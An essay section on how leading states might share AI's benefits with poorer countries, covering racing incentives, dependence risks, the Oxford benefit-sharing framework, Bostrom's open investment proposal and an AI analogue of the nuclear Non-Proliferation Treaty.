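Some donors simply want to reduce poverty. Leading states also have selfish reasons to share, and Dennis and colleagues think these may matter more as competition between the United States and China grows. A country that supplies AI abroad gains customers and allies. It can also offer access in return for help with export controls or safety rules, which are hard to enforce if other countries ignore them.

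Sharing can directly protect the country that shares. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit would endanger everyone's satellites. Similarly, an AI system that spotted a new virus in Malawian clinic records could protect Americans as well as Malawians.

A promise to share might also persuade a country not to race for the most powerful AI. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country that is behind, racing costs it 10, and its chance of winning is 20%. Racing is then worth 10 on average, so the country should stay out if the leader credibly promises it 15. But if the leader shares advanced chips that double the country's chance of winning to 40%, racing is worth 30 and a promise of 15 is no longer enough. It is therefore safer to share money or finished medicines with a rival than the means to build AI.

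### Security, speed and dependence

Terrorists or hostile governments could misuse shared AI, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Sharing through the cloud is safer because the operator can check what people are running, refuse dangerous uses and close accounts. But the same controls let the operator cut off a country for political reasons, so the forms of sharing that are safest for the giver usually leave the recipient with the least secure access.

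How much sharing slows the leading companies depends on how much computing power they give up. If a company's computing power doubles every year, losing 1% of it sets the company back by about five days, and losing 10% sets it back by about eight weeks. A small pool of computing power for poor countries would hardly delay new medicines, but a much larger one might. People who think safety research needs more time could welcome that delay.

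Recipients worry most about becoming dependent on donors. If a health ministry builds its clinics around a donated AI system and the donor withdraws it, the ministry may be worse off than if it had never accepted the gift. A powerful state could also restrict a technology that would have spread through trade, then demand concessions for lifting the restriction. Dennis and colleagues warn that even well-meant conditions can create dependence, such as a requirement to use donated computing power only with the donor's software or under its monitoring.

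Rich countries also lack assured access to new AI models. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that in spring 2026 the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120. Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access. A minister in Singapore warned parliament not to assume that the country would always get new models early.

Chinese open-weight models offer some protection. DeepSeek released V4 in April at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7, and a US government centre judged it about eight months behind the best American models. But such a model may have hidden flaws or backdoors, and a buyer can't see the data and methods used to build it. A government that relies on Chinese models instead of American ones also still depends on another country. The World Bank advises designing public systems so that they can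 switch between several models, which seems wiser than choosing either country's.

### The Oxford framework

A group led from Oxford has tried to combine sharing with limits on what spreads. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, join three things: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. They want fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", and they outline what countries in the Global Majority need before they are ready. (The Global Majority is the group of mostly poorer countries in which most people live.)

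A country would therefore have to meet safety requirements and be ready to run AI systems. The obvious safety requirement is joining an international agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which considers a similar exchange, suggests making participation in a governance regime a condition of membership and perhaps excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Members might also have to accept audits and report how they use shared computing power. To be ready, a country would need at least electricity, internet connections and people who can run the systems.

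For example, Malawi might agree to let inspectors check its data centres and to keep the most dangerous biological models out of the country. In return, it could get computing time, training for its engineers and a medical model that will not help design viruses.

The safety conditions are reasonable if they apply to every country, including those that own the most dangerous models. Readiness is a worse condition, because a country without reliable electricity would fail it for the same reason it needs help. Donors could pay for power and training first. Money should not depend on technical readiness, since people can spend cash whether or not their government can run a data centre.

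A workshop behind the framework produced more specific plans. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that India host the first hub of a public AI network. The hub would give partner countries computing credits, run models in many languages and train government staff. India already has the supercomputers, and its public payment system shows it can run digital services on a huge scale.

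The workshop also recommended patent pools, in which owners license many patents together. These have helped poor countries get HIV drugs, but like compulsory licences, they would not give anyone a closed model's secret parameters.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments anywhere buy shares in a leading AI company, probably an American one, or in several such companies. Even rival states could invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20% of a company for each country. The host government would still regulate the company, but it would promise not to nationalise it, force out foreign shareholders or impose special punitive taxes.

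He hopes this would make rivals less desperate. A Chinese investor who owned part of an American company would gain if that company won the race, and so would have a reason to oppose sabotage. Rich and powerful people in many countries would also defend the company's property rights because their money was at stake. The company could make seizure even harder by putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments keys that, used together, could shut down its machines.

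Owning shares would not necessarily bring much influence. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000. If 1% of all shares were special, their owners would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would let anyone buy ordinary shares, but might limit special shares to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework.

He argues that open investment would still be fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient of share ownership worldwide is around 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 means one person owns everything. If the United States nationalised AI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be 0.96.

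This comparison is much less helpful for someone with no savings. A Malawian farmer who can't buy shares would own nothing under either plan. A poor American would do much better under nationalisation, if the stakes really are equal. The poorer half of Americans would own half of the project, whereas the poorer half of American households now hold about 1% of corporate shares and mutual funds.

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence as individual investors, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. Suppose Malawi's government spent $100 million on AI shares, a little under $5 per citizen. If the shares rose a hundredfold, they would be worth about $450 per citizen. But the same $100 million would pay for a year of generic lenacapavir for 2.5 million people, and people who died of AIDS while the shares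 were rising would not benefit from them.

The farmer might also benefit indirectly. Competition between several companies could lower prices, charities that held shares could help her, and governments could tax the dividends. Bostrom adds that if AI made some people extremely rich, a single slightly generous owner could provide for everyone. That may be true, but she would then depend on a gift, whereas ownership was supposed to give her more security.

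The promise not to seize the company would protect a small Malawian fund as well as a billionaire. It would also rule out the Sanders bill, and perhaps any tax heavy enough to stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. Bostrom describes his model as basically a more complete form of the status quo, and does not claim much conviction in it. Because the model stays close to the status quo, it is easier to adopt than most alternatives, but it also does little for the people the status quo leaves out.

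### The nuclear bargain

ICT4Peace (2026) argues that a binding agreement on extreme AI risks will attract broad support only if it also offers access. It cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an AI version of that regime's main treaty, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the 1968 treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members gave up the right to such weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they were to share in the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.

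The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a fairly good record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do, partly because the United States protected allies such as Japan and West Germany. The treaty has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

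Its record on sharing is weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps poor countries use radiation to treat cancer, breed crops and control pests. In the 1990s, it helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, by releasing sterilised males. But the agency's main fund for such work aims to collect only about €100 million a year for around 150 countries and territories, less than €1 million each.

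Nuclear power has spread much less widely. Just over 30 countries produce it, none of them low-income. Access has often brought dependence too. Russia, for example, is building Bangladesh's first nuclear power station and lending about 90% of the cost.

The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak largely because the treaty has precise rules on inspections but no amounts or dates for sharing nuclear technology. Countries that supply the technology weakened the bargain further in 2008, when they allowed nuclear trade with India, which had tested bombs and never signed the treaty. A country that had given up weapons in return for access could reasonably feel cheated. Dennis and colleagues note that the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time.

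An AI treaty could avoid some of this by stating how much computing power, money or access each member would receive, and when. If the leading states stopped delivering, the other members' obligations could lapse. Delivery would be easier than with reactors, because a company can open an AI service to a new country in a day. Cheating would be harder to detect, because inspectors can measure uranium but a stolen copy of an AI model fits on a few hard drives.

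### Why leading states would share, and what they have promised

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that appeals to justice will persuade leading states to share much. They expect the United States and China to use sharing as they use foreign aid, to win allies and influence. Earlier agreements give little reason for optimism. Poor countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have often received little of what came from it, such as pandemic products. The United Nations has called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most countries still have little share in the space economy.

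Self-interest may be enough to motivate countries to share AI benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could offer other countries AI-derived money or monitored access to its best models if they join a safety coalition. This could also help secure its lead, which would give it more time for safety work. The essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Providing a cheap malaria drug would share benefits, while shipping advanced chips comes closer to sharing power.

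Recipients can also bargain. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so Wiaterek and Snoeij think it might be able to demand better terms, including help developing its own AI. Smaller countries could negotiate as a region, as Latin American countries already do when they buy medicines. Rivalry between the great powers also gives poor countries cheaper AI without any treaty. According to ORF Middle East, Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026.

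These replies are good reasons to expect wide access to ordinary AI services, but they give a leading state little reason to send money to people who can offer nothing in return. That matters more if machines replace most workers and poor countries stop catching up with rich ones. The Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's gains, argues that the main task in such a world would be to guarantee access and redistribute wealth, because AI could already do almost anything.

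The strongest reason for hope is that rich countries could give far more aid without voters having to accept giving a larger share of national income. A country with a national income of $30 trillion that gives away 0.2% of it gives $60 billion a year. If AI made its economy ten times larger, the same 0.2% would be $600 billion, enough to give $750 a year to each of the 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day. However, voters might become less generous, and even existing targets have proved hard to meet. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

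The commitments so far are small or vague. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries, about 12 cents for each of those 800 million people. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. The UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends using it to draft detailed annexes that governments could negotiate, which would be more useful than another statement of principles.

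The broadest statement of principles is the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. According to The National (2026), 86 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, and its premise is that all of humanity should share AI equitably. Because it is not a treaty, a country that ignores it faces no penalty. Less than four months later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of the other 85 countries, from its best models.
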